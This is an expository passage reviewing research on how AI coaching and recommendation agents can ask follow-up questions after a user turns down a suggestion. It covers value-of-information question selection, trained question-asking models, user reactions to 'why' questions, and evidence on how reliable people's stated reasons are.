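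Interviews beat having no information about the person on all three topics, although for email addresses only interviews that used made-up examples did so reliably. In most comparisons, interviews also beat a paragraph that participants wrote about their own preferences, and participants found them no more demanding than writing one. Yes/no questions did better than the paragraph on every topic, though the bread study was too small to be conclusive. The paragraphs did badly partly because people left things out or got them wrong. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

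The team told GPT-4 to ask something informative and easy to answer, but gave it no formula for choosing questions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to calculate whether a question is worth asking. Its agent asks a language model to estimate the probability of each thing the user might want, propose a few questions, and predict the answers. It re-estimates the probabilities after each imagined answer, computes the question's value, and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. If no question's value exceeds the penalty, the agent stops asking and acts.

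To make this feasible, Dong and colleagues allow only yes/no and multiple-choice questions. They tested the agent on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for each question. But the researchers chose the penalties themselves and didn't measure how much a question bothers a person. The agent also looks only one question ahead, so it could fail as in Boutilier's example.

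Training can also teach a model to ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts with a written profile of a film viewer. A large model orders the facts in the profile from general to specific and writes a question for each. The method then removes the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, such as a limited interest in animated musicals, and ending with favourite genres. A smaller model, Gemma 7B, learns to reverse this process by taking a partial profile and producing the question that would recover the next missing fact.

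When it starts from an empty profile, the trained model asks about genres and decades first, then directors, and later humour or special effects. After up to ten questions, the team compared the profile the model had built with the original. The overlap in wording, measured by ROUGE, was 0.68, compared with 0.4 before training. Storing each question with its answer also helped the model avoid repeating itself.

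But all the users were simulated, and the training rewards the agent for recovering the user's profile, including facts that would never change which film it recommends. Starting with general questions also suits a new user better than one who has just refused something. After a refusal, the agent has a specific gym to ask about, and a question about the user's general attitude to exercise would make no use of it.

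Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, include the user's effort in the training. Their agents fix software or search the web for simulated users who make vague requests. Each simulated user also has a precise version of the request, which determines how much effort a question takes:

| Question | Effect on the agent's reward |
|---|---|
| The precise request contains the answer | +0.05 if all the agent's questions are like this |
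| The user thinks about it but can't answer | −0.1 each |
| The user would have to look something up or investigate | −0.5 each |

The agent loses further reward if it ignores how a user likes to interact. Some simulated users want no questions, and others answer only at the beginning or only when they can pick from a list.

In a preliminary test, an agent trained without the effort rewards asked 4.65 questions per task, and 51% of them were good. With the penalties, it asked 0.81 questions per task, and 90% were good. Adding the small bonus raised the number of questions to 1.10 and the share of good ones to 93%. In one software task, the fully trained agent asked at least one question about every vague request, up from half before training, but seldom asked about precise requests.

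Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents. Participants said the trained agent asked about the right number of questions in 79% of cases. Its overall satisfaction score was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained version and 3.79 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 solved more of the problems (85% against 71%). But the trained agent also asked more high-effort questions than the other two, despite the penalties. Participants complained that it asked generic and repeated questions, and that it kept returning to the same point when they couldn't supply a detail. Training with simulated users had evidently taught it only imperfectly what real people find hard to answer.

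### Three questions to ask after a refusal

Suppose the user has just turned down the gym at seven. The agent could ask an open question, offer a choice between two options, or check whether the refusal is a one-time exception.

| Question | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "What put you off?" | A cause the agent hadn't considered | How much the cause matters, and often how long it will last |
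| "Would you rather have a gym 1 km away for £12 or one 5 km away for £8?" | How the user trades distance against price | Any concern on which the two gyms don't differ |
| "Is this just for tonight?" | Whether to change the long-term user model | What was wrong with the suggestion |

The open question can reveal the most, but the agent has to interpret the reply, and the user may have no answer ready. If so, a coach could offer examples or an explanation, as Saracay and colleagues did in their sweater study. People can also add detail when they answer a yes/no question. In the GATE study, someone asked about political articles replied that they tried to avoid politics but sometimes read about it anyway.

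A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, but it can measure a trade-off that people find hard to put into words. Suppose one gym is four kilometres nearer than another but costs £4 more. If the user picks the nearer gym, each kilometre saved is worth more than £1 to them. If the agent then raises that gym's price to £16, making it £8 dearer than the distant one, and the user switches, a kilometre is worth less than £2. This works only if the gyms are otherwise alike. If the nearer one is also quieter, the agent can't tell whether distance or noise determined the choice.

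Asking about an exception helps almost entirely by improving later suggestions. Suppose a user refuses the gym, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the refusal was a one-off and a 30% chance that the user has a lasting objection. On an ordinary evening, the gym is worth 8 if the refusal was a one-off and 2 if the objection is lasting, while a home workout is worth 5 either way. Without asking, the agent would keep suggesting the gym, for an average of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. With a reliable answer, it would switch to home workouts if the objection is lasting, which raises the average to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1. The question is therefore worth 0.9 per future evening, or 9 over ten evenings. It is worth nothing tonight because the user has already refused the gym, so an agent that considers only the current suggestion would never ask it.

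The best question depends on what the user has already said. After a bare "no", the agent should usually ask the open question. After "too far", the agent already knows the reason, so asking whether distance matters only tonight is likely to be more useful. The choice question helps once the agent knows which two features conflict. Coactive critiquing waits for contradictory corrections before asking for an explanation, so it asks fewer questions but gets the first explanation later.

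### When to stop asking

In the example of gyms A and B, answers are right 80% of the time. If the first answer was "quiet", a second, equally reliable question can't change the suggestion. Another "quiet" would support A, and "price" would only cancel the first answer, leaving A the better choice, as it was before any questions. Two further answers of "price" would change the suggestion, but this is so unlikely that the chance to ask both questions is worth only about 0.4.

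If the first answer was "price", the answer to a second question could cancel it and switch the suggestion from B back to A. This happens with probability 0.36 and gains 1.4 points, so the second question is worth about 0.5 points. An agent that deducts 1 point per question should stop in both cases, while one that deducts 0.3 should ask again after "price". These figures assume that errors in the two answers are independent. Repeating the same question would probably produce the same mistake.

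This rule is hard to apply because the agent has to express annoyance and utility on the same scale. The agent can instead stop when the risk of a bad suggestion is small enough. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) does this for choices between two options. Its agent stops when the estimated chance of losing more than 5% of the best option's value is at most 10%, or when it reaches its question limit.

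In one simulated setting, the agent asked 11 opening questions and then 14 more on average, and few people would answer 25 questions about a gym. The stopping rule ended 68% of the runs, and the rest continued until the budget ran out. Only 0.4% of the runs that the rule ended had lost more than 5%. With noisier answers, the rule ended only 51% of the runs, and 1.8% of those had lost more than 5%.

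An agent needs to ask fewer questions if it can learn from other people's answers, as Chajewska and colleagues' program did. *VISTA* (2026) predicts how someone will answer a survey after asking a few of its questions, and it learns when to stop. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions. By then, its predictions had improved 93.5% as much as they would have with all of the person's answers, and continuing to ten questions brought no significant gain. This suggests that the first few well-chosen questions bring most of the benefit, although predicted survey answers are easier to check than whether a coach has understood someone.

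Questions also have a drawback that none of these rules include. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the person's instructions. For example, the lock had to be in place within a week, but the assistant might recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive.

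| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty ones | 39% | 52% |

Some of the increase in acceptance was justified, because the assistant used the answers to make recommendations that better fitted people's preferences. But that doesn't explain why people also accepted more faulty recommendations. They were especially likely to miss a fault on a topic the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of those recommendations unchanged, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. Someone who had said they would install the lock themselves saw that the assistant had used that answer, and might not notice the delivery date.

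This means that a user's acceptance is weaker evidence after the agent has asked a question. If the user says "too far", answers two questions and then accepts the next gym, the agent shouldn't conclude that the gym meets all their requirements. It could list those requirements next to the suggestion so the user can check them more easily.

### Suggesting something instead of asking

The agent can often learn as much from a revised suggestion as from a question. Suppose it shows gyms A and B together and lets the user pick. A user who cares about quiet picks A, which is worth 10 to them, and a user who cares about price picks B, which is worth 9. The expected utility is 9.6, the same as if the agent had asked a question first and received a perfect answer, and the user gets to choose a gym without answering a question first.

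Viappiani and Boutilier prove that if users always pick the option they like best, the best set of options to recommend is also the best choice question with that number of options, for an agent that looks one step ahead. The agent can therefore help the user and learn about them at the same time, so it can let the user decide when to stop. The result still holds, with minor changes, under one simple model of mistaken choices. Under a more realistic model, in which people confuse options of similar value more often, the best set to recommend is still close to the best question.

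The top-scoring options usually don't make the best set. Suppose a third gym, almost identical to A, is worth 9.9 to a user who cares about quiet and 2 to one who cares about price. Its expected utility is 6.74, well above B's 5.4, so a ranked list would show A and its near-copy. The agent would learn almost nothing from the user's pick, and a user who cares about price would have no good option.

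Viappiani and Boutilier also found a fast way to build such sets. The agent starts with any set, replaces each option with the one it would recommend if the user picked that option, and repeats this until the set stops changing. This took 0.05 seconds on the 506 products, where an exact search had taken two weeks, but it doesn't always find the best set.

People often don't want to be asked a question, which is another argument for making a suggestion instead. In a survey for *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), participants most often preferred a direct answer over a follow-up question, but they were more open to questions when someone had asked for advice or described a dilemma.

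But the proof compares a set of suggestions only with other choice questions, not with an open question or with "Is this just for tonight?". If the user picks B this evening, the agent still doesn't know whether they will want a cheap gym next week. A wrong suggestion can also do more harm than asking a question, for example if the agent books a class that the user can't cancel.

If a user rejects a gym as "too far", a coaching agent could therefore suggest a closer gym and a home workout, and say that it has assumed travel was the problem. The user can accept one of them or correct the assumption. If they reject both suggestions, the agent should stop making suggestions and ask an open question, because the real obstacle is probably something missing from its model.

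## How do people react when an agent asks why they did not follow its advice?

An open question such as "What put you off?" takes time to answer, and someone who has just skipped a workout they meant to do may also hear it as a reproach. Pei-Yu Chen, Myrthe Tielman, Dirk Heylen, Catholijn Jonker and Birna van Riemsdijk, who work at Dutch universities, studied such reactions. They first discussed written conversations with a few people, then had a larger group talk to a chatbot. Chen's dissertation covers both studies and reproduces the conversations.

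### Reading conversations about missed workouts

Chen and colleagues ran two online focus groups, with thirteen people in total, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read about John, a fictional 55-year-old salesman with high blood pressure, whose support agent plans his exercise and meals. In the six scenarios, it rains on a running day, John is too tired to exercise, he wants pizza and cake on his birthday, he gets bored with his schedule, he cycles to work for a reason the agent hasn't guessed, or the agent keeps insisting after he says no. Some scenarios came in two versions, and participants said which they preferred and why.

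In the rain scenario, John says, "It's raining outside. I don't want to go running today." In the shorter version, the agent establishes that rain rules out running, suggests cycling, learns that rain rules out cycling too, and suggests a workout at home. In the longer version, it asks, "Why do you not want to go running when it's raining?" John says he would get wet, which isn't comfortable. The agent asks, "Does that mean comfort is more important than your health?" John protests that he would rather exercise indoors and have both comfort and health.

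Both versions end with John exercising at home. In the longer one, the agent also learns that he cares about comfort, which it could use on other days and for other activities. But most participants disliked this kind of probing, finding it annoying or irrelevant even when they understood what the agent was trying to learn. One said that the question about comfort and health "just gives me guilt".

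Not everyone objected to being asked why. One participant, choosing between two versions of a conversation, picked the one that "tries to understand my reasoning". Asking less could also annoy people. Someone complained that the agent suggested another outdoor activity after John had mentioned the rain. An agent that asks fewer questions has to draw more of the obvious conclusions itself.

Participants reacted badly when the agent named John's values, whether to check them or to show understanding. In the birthday scenario, the agent replies to his plans with "Okay, I know enjoyment is also important to you." Participants found such remarks passive-aggressive or sarcastic. In another scenario, John says the bus to work is convenient, and the agent asks whether convenience is important to him so that it can register this in the system. One person couldn't see the point of the question. Another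 understood that it was meant to help the app learn about its user but still thought it was "not user friendly".

In the longer preprint on the same focus groups, Chen and colleagues distinguish people's feelings about themselves from their feelings about the agent. Participants said they would feel judged or punished when the agent called the birthday food unhealthy and proposed a bland diet to balance it. The agent seemed annoying when it reminded John that he had set the goal himself, and rude when it listed his lapses with a string of questions. An agent that only measured whether users liked it could miss their guilt, because they may blame themselves and not the app.

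Participants also didn't want the agent to just give in. When John said he was too tired and the agent replied "Okay", one participant said the agent wasn't fighting him but wasn't helping him get healthier. They preferred that it suggest an alternative, such as moving the run to the next day. They also wanted it to explain factually why a choice was bad for him, such as its effect on blood sugar, and to show some sympathy before giving advice.

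People disagreed about how often the agent should ask. One wanted it to ask about exercise every time, even on tiring days, while another wanted it to move the session without asking. A third would uninstall an app that carried on after being told to stop. One suggested letting people choose between a tough trainer and an empathetic one.

These reactions are a weak guide to how users in general would feel. The participants were 26 years old on average, came from the researchers' networks or social media advertisements, and had to imagine being a 55-year-old man with a medical condition. They only read the conversations instead of taking part in them. Chen and colleagues also didn't count how many people shared each opinion.

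The wording of the conversations is another problem. "Does that mean comfort is more important than your health?" is a question about John's values, but it is also an accusation that he has the wrong ones. Participants may have objected to the accusation rather than the subject. Chen and colleagues offer several other explanations: values are abstract, few people are used to discussing them with an app, the conversation may have become personal too quickly, and a request for reasons can sound like a demand for a justification. The focus groups couldn't show which of these mattered most.

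### Climbing from a detail to a value

The longer rain conversation resembles laddering, an interview technique in which the interviewer keeps asking why until a concrete detail leads to a value. Laddering comes from personality psychology, and designers use it to explore what people want from a product. The interviewer tries to connect an attribute of the situation to its consequence for the person, and then to the value that makes the consequence matter. For John, the attribute is rain, the consequence is getting wet and the value is comfort.

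Suppose a user says the gym is too far, and the agent asks why the distance matters. The user explains that they would get home after their children's bedtime. If the agent asks why that matters, the user says they want time with their family. If the agent knew only that the gym was too far, it would look for a closer one. Once it knows about bedtime, it can also suggest the same gym at lunchtime. Knowing that family comes first would help it with other suggestions too.

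The agent could instead give the user a questionnaire about values, but the answers can be incomplete or hypothetical, and they don't show which value mattered on a particular evening. Laddering starts from a real decision, so each answer stays connected to it. However, every step requires another "why", and the focus groups suggested that people would resent that.

### Three ways of asking

Chen and colleagues recruited 234 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific to find out how people respond when they hold such a conversation themselves. More than four fifths of the participants were under 35. Each participant told a chatbot about one health goal and three situations in which they might struggle to stick to it. The chatbot picked one of these situations at random and asked about it in one of three formats.

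| Step | Exploratory why-questions | Focused open questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What particular factors related to the situation influence your choice?" | "What social aspects in this situation contribute to your choice?" |
| 2 | "Why is it important to you?" | "What contextual aspects in this situation contribute to your choice?" |
| 3 | "What feeling does it give you?" | "What personal values contribute to your choice in this situation?" |
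| 4 | "Why is that?" | – |

The why-questions follow the idea of laddering. The focused questions came with short definitions of their terms. The multiple-choice format asked the same three questions as the focused one, but people picked their answers from lists. The lists included options for their role in the situation (parent, colleague, friend), the weather, the travel time, the time of day, and nine values such as security, self-respect, and fun and enjoyment.

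At the end, the chatbot summarised each person's answers. Participants rated how accurate and complete the summary was, how they had experienced the conversation, and how they felt.

| Average rating | Why-questions | Focused questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of the conversation (1 to 7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Accuracy of the summary (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Completeness of the summary (1 to 5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
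| Shame (1 to 5) | 2.66 | 2.45 | 2.42 |
| Guilt (1 to 5) | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.74 |
| Authentic pride (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |

People enjoyed the why-questions least, possibly because they took more effort to answer. The average rating for why-questions was about a quarter of a point below that for focused questions, which is small given that individual ratings typically differed from their group's average by about 0.9. Participants rated the experience of multiple choice well but thought it gave a less complete account of their reasons. This difference in completeness was about 0.4 points on a shorter scale, which is larger relative to the spread of the ratings. Accuracy hardly differed between the formats.

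The focused questions did well on both experience and completeness, but their experience ratings varied with education. Among people with a degree, they got the highest rating, 4.42, compared with 4.02 for the why-questions. Among people whose education had ended with high school, they got the lowest, 4.25, compared with 4.43 for the why-questions and 4.55 for multiple choice. The high-school groups were small, with 17 to 30 participants per format. Still, simpler wording in the focused questions might narrow the difference, since few people use the phrase "contextual aspects" outside a university.

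### Less guilt than the focus groups suggested

Chen and colleagues expected the why-questions to cause more shame and guilt. Average levels of both were slightly higher with these questions, but the differences were not significant. People who were generally prone to shame reported more of both emotions.

However, authentic pride, the kind people take in an achievement, was about 0.3 points lower after the why-questions than after the focused ones. Psychologists link this kind of pride to persistence with goals. Chen and colleagues suggest that repeated requests for reasons may have made people feel that the agent doubted their goal was worth pursuing. That would be a serious side effect for a coach, since coaching depends on the user continuing to want the goal.

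The results don't show that asking is harmless. Every participant answered questions about a difficulty, so there was no group that wasn't asked, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure emotions immediately before the conversation. They could therefore compare the formats but couldn't tell whether any of them had made people feel worse.

The situations were also easier to discuss than a real lapse, because participants were describing obstacles they expected to meet, and the chatbot had never given them any advice to ignore. Chen acknowledges in the dissertation that people might react more strongly in real life. The focus groups, however, may have exaggerated the problem, because the conversations they read contained remarks about unhealthy food and misplaced priorities. The chatbot in the experiment only asked its questions and summarised the answers, so its more neutral wording could explain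 the contrast between the studies.

### What each question brought out

Chen and colleagues also checked how much the agent learned at each step. They counted an answer as new if it contained anything the participant hadn't already said, then noted which new answers mentioned a value. Multiplying the percentage of answers that were new by the percentage of new answers that mentioned a value gives the share of all answers that revealed a new value.

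| Question | Answers with new information | New answers that mentioned a value | All answers that revealed a new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors that influenced the choice | 83% | 3% | 2% |
| "Why is it important to you?" | 62% | 23% | 14% |
| "What feeling does it give you?" | 79% | 3% | 2% |
| "Why is that?" | 27% | 29% | 8% |
| Focused question about personal values | 51% | 30% | 15% |

Nearly three quarters of people had nothing to add by the fourth question in the chain of why questions. They may have run out of reasons or patience, or found "Why is that?" unclear after a question about feelings. An agent that stopped after three questions would have missed some values but avoided asking most people a pointless question.

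Most people didn't reveal a value in either format. Even when the chatbot asked directly for personal values and explained the term, only about 15% named one they hadn't already mentioned. Asking "Why is it important to you?" worked almost as well, without using the word "values". The whole why-chain took four questions and brought out new values from about 27% of participants, assuming nobody revealed one at more than one step.

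Answers to the why-questions rarely revealed who else was involved. Only about 5% of answers to the opening question gave new information about other people, compared with about 39% of answers to the focused question about social aspects. A user may skip the gym because a friend is visiting, but often won't mention the friend when asked a general question about the situation. An agent that needs to know should ask whether someone else's plans affected the decision.

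Some answers were also irrelevant. In the why-format, about 15% of responses explained why people had set their goal, not what was keeping them from it. The likely cause is the word "it" in "Why is it important to you?", which could refer to the goal or to the obstacle. Multiple choice also produced errors. One participant, who had said they were too ill to go to the gym, picked "contact frequency", meaning how often they saw another person, as a factor in the decision.

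### The reasons that weren't on the list

Many answers to the why-questions didn't fit the three categories that Chen and colleagues had prepared: the social situation, the context and personal values. The researchers sorted the rest into seven topics:

- **Individual challenges**, such as a health condition.
- **Environmental and societal challenges**, such as restrictions at work.
- **Priorities and preferences**, including simple likes and dislikes.
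- **Norms and obligations**, or what people felt they ought to do.
- **Beliefs**, both cultural and factual.
- **Tangible outcomes**, the practical results of doing or not doing something.
- **Emotional outcomes**, or how the person would feel afterwards.

The agent should respond differently to each of these topics. A health condition or a fixed shift pattern will affect most of its suggestions, so Chen and colleagues recommend asking about these when the user sets up the app. That would save the user from explaining the same obstacle after each refusal. A dislike of treadmills may have no value behind it, in which case asking "why" again would achieve little. An outcome the user mentions may or may not reveal a value. One participant wanted to take care of loved ones, which clearly expresses a value. Another said, "I will go to jail for negligence", which explains the decision without revealing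 much about what the person cares about.

The order in which topics came up offers some clues about how an agent could learn people's values without asking about them directly. When people answered the opening question by talking about the social situation, 43% of the topics in their next answer were values. The figure was 40% after norms and obligations, 33% after contextual details and 29% after tangible outcomes. People who began with a general obstacle, such as their working conditions, more often went on to talk about practical outcomes or preferences. After the question about feelings, values came up more than any other topic.

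Some of these percentages are based on very few answers. About 75 people answered the why-questions, and only around four of them gave new social information at the first step. The pattern is plausible, but it should be tested in a larger study before anyone builds a fixed script on it. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with challenges, then moving to preferences, then to outcomes, obligations, beliefs and feelings, and finally to values. They expect an agent to depart from this order when the user's answers make another order more suitable.

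Vague reasons need a different follow-up. Participants often said that they lacked time, energy or motivation, or weren't in the right mood. The agent can't tell from "I don't have time" what is keeping the user busy or whether they could reschedule it. Asking "What's keeping you busy this week?" could give the agent a detail to plan around, which it would miss by asking "Why is that important to you?"

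### Wording a follow-up

Several questions in the studies went wrong, and small changes might have helped. The rewordings below are only illustrations, since Chen and colleagues compared formats and didn't test different wordings of the same question.

| Original wording | Problem | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "Does that mean comfort is more important than your health?" | It made a reader feel guilty | "Would you like an indoor workout on wet days?" |
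| "But you set the goal to go running today." | It made the agent seem annoying | "Would tomorrow be better for your run?" |
| "Is this a one-time thing?" | Readers found it odd | "Shall I suggest the gym again on Thursday?" |
| "Why is it important to you?" | "It" could mean the goal or the obstacle | "What would getting home earlier let you do?" |
| "What contextual aspects in this situation contribute to your choice?" | About 15% of answers gave new contextual details | "Was it the journey, the weather, the time or something else?" |

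The alternative questions are about the plan or the situation, so the user doesn't have to defend a decision, and the agent can still learn the same information. If the user is happy to hear about the gym again on Thursday, tonight's refusal was probably an exception. If the user says getting home earlier would let them put the children to bed, the agent has found the consequence in the ladder and may not need to ask for the value.

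Chen and colleagues cite Dewdney and Michell's 1997 advice to librarians on finding out what a reader needs. A bare "why" can provoke an unhelpful or even hostile reply, so they recommend phrasing the question neutrally and giving some context for it. An agent could say, "I'd like to suggest something that suits you better. What made the gym difficult tonight?" Giving a reason for the question would also have helped the focus-group participant who couldn't see why the app asked about convenience.

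An agent can also make the question gentler by first mentioning why someone might not want to follow the advice and making clear that this is understandable. Chen proposes this in the dissertation, drawing on work by Abdulrahman and colleagues, whose agent tailored its explanations to each user's beliefs and goals. For instance, the agent could say, "Lots of people find that gym a long way to go after work. Was it the journey, or something else?" The user can then agree with a reason instead of coming up with an excuse.

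The experiment supports this idea only indirectly. Participants liked choosing from a list about as much as answering focused questions, but they felt the list left out some of their reasons. Chen therefore suggests combining a list with a box for the user's own words.

The agent also needs to be careful with sympathy. A focus-group participant wanted it to say "I know you're tired" first, which seems right when the user has just said they're tired. But Chen cites research suggesting that people who aren't stressed may get on better with an agent that doesn't make empathetic remarks. If someone turns down the gym to go to the cinema, "I'm sorry you're having a hard day" would show that the agent had ignored their reason.

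The chatbot in the experiment couldn't adjust its questions like this because it followed a fixed script. Chen thinks language models could make such conversations more responsive by adapting each question to the last answer. A model could replace "Why is it important to you?" with a question about the bedtime or deadline the user just mentioned. But Chen warns that this flexibility could make the agent harder to control, which matters when it gives health advice.

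The agent also has to decide when a deeper question is worth the discomfort. In December 2024, Chen discussed the idea with experts in diabetes care. According to the notes, consultations seldom touch on values or emotions at first, and turn to them only if the patient's behaviour doesn't change. One comment was that a conversational agent shouldn't ask personal questions at all. A coach could follow the same order as the consultations, asking about the journey after the first refusal and about what the user would rather do with the evening only after several refusals.

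In the scenario with the pushy agent, John says he doesn't feel like going to the gym, that there is no reason, and that the agent can't help. The agent reminds him of his goal and his health three more times, until he tells it to stop being so annoying. It learns nothing from those turns. After John said there was no reason, it could have suggested going another day and left him alone.

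## Can the reasons people give be trusted?

If an agent asks what made the gym difficult, most users will give a reason, but it may not be what made them refuse. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people can't observe the mental processes behind their choices, so they explain those choices much as an onlooker would, by naming a plausible cause. A user might say "too far" because people often skip distant gyms, when a gloomy photo of the changing room was what put them off. On this account, people are often right about their reasons, but only because the plausible cause is often the real one.

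### Causes that people leave out

In one study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Learning pairs such as "ocean–moon" raised the share who gave a related answer, such as "Tide" for a detergent, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

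These students may have been partly right. A student whose mother uses Tide could have named it both for that reason and because of the word pair, and missed the second cause. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge this, and also that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused their decision process, not whether they know the process itself.

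A recent experiment gives a more favourable picture. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described in a table of nine features. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The team calculated the weights that best explained each person's choices and compared them with the reported ones. Other people, paid for accuracy, tried to work out a participant's weights from the choices alone.

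| Average correlation with the weights behind the choices | Homes | Films |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own report | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| An observer's estimate | 0.63 | 0.32 |

A second study with homes gave a correlation of 0.86. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still high without them, at 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts, if any, they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

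The participants did better than the observers, which suggests that people don't explain themselves only as an onlooker would. This is a reason for an agent to ask users as well as watch them. But accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the team measured explained who did well, including how insightful people felt they were, so an agent can't assume that a confident user is accurate.

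One way to reconcile these results comes from the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who argued that people can report reliably on what they are attending to, especially during a task or straight afterwards, but have to guess when asked about something they never attended to. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing and showed them every feature in a table, whereas few people notice where a pair of stockings is laid out. A user who dismisses a gym suggestion while getting off a train may also have paid little attention, so the agent should ask soon afterwards, and about features that were on the screen.

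### Justifying a choice they never made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individual people giving a reason that couldn't be true. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

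Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. The total rose to no more than 26% when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, participants noticed no more than 27% of swaps at the time. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some explanations described features that only the rejected face had. Others fitted the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

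Other laboratories have replicated the choice blindness finding many times. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerised version with participants in Singapore, people reported noticing 16.9% of the swaps at the time. They may have noticed others without mentioning them.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this with 64 people, using a computer to swap eight of each person's choices. Afterwards, they told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs.

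| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |

Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened after a swap, whether or not they reported it. Many who didn't report a swap said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the mismatch was part of the experiment. The evidence is weaker for faces, which the original study used, because participants could later identify few of the swaps they hadn't reported. They may have forgotten those swaps or never noticed them.

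For an agent, it is hardly more reassuring if people notice a swap without reporting it than if they miss it. Of the ten people who reported no swaps of photographs, eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen, and all ten could pick out swapped pairs later. If a coach says, "You skipped the gym because of the crowds, so what bothered you about them?", a user who skipped it for another reason might well describe a crowd.

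Better questions can help. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment but carefully interviewed some participants about how they had made their choice. After these interviews, people detected about 80% of the swaps. The interviewer helped them recall the moment of choosing instead of asking them to justify the result. An agent could similarly ask, "What was the first thing you noticed about the suggestion?", although a chatbot asking about a missed workout can't count on having a trained interviewer's time or skill.

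### When giving reasons changes the choice

Asking for a reason can also make a preference worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote about their choice of university subject. The ratings correlated with those of trained experts at 0.11 for the students who had analysed the jams and 0.55 for those who had not.

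Wilson and Schooler attribute this to people writing down whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then giving it too much weight. In their second study, of 243 students choosing courses, those who analysed their reasons also agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let people choose a poster to take home. Those who had thought about their reasons chose a different type of poster from those who hadn't, and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. This study is more relevant to a personal agent than the jam study because it measures people's own satisfaction rather than their agreement with experts.

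The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out that most students tasted all five jams before giving reasons for any of them, so they may have forgotten some of the flavours. In an early version of the study, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more with the experts, but five people are too few to be conclusive.

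Later results are mixed. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions*, found that giving reasons before rating complex options made no significant difference. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that giving reasons worsened judgments on a task that suits intuition but improved them on one that calls for analysis. Asking why a user rejected a phone contract is therefore less risky for an agent than asking why they disliked a song. After a disliked song, the agent may learn more by playing another than by asking for reasons.

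The reason a user gives for one choice can be wrong and still predict their next choice. Suppose a user refuses a gym because they feel unfit beside the regulars, but says it is "too far". If they also dislike long journeys, they will refuse other distant gyms, and the agent will do well not to suggest them. But it will fail when it suggests a nearby gym full of athletes. A reason that predicts the user's choices is enough for tonight's suggestion, but the agent needs to know whether it was the cause before applying it to a new kind of situation.

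### Helping someone form a preference without steering them

People often construct preferences while deciding, so an agent's questions, examples and explanations can create the preference they seem to uncover. The agent can't avoid this by staying neutral, because any example draws attention to something. It can help the user by giving them accurate information and leaving them able to conclude either way. But it is steering them if it pushes towards one conclusion through what it selects, leaves out or repeats.

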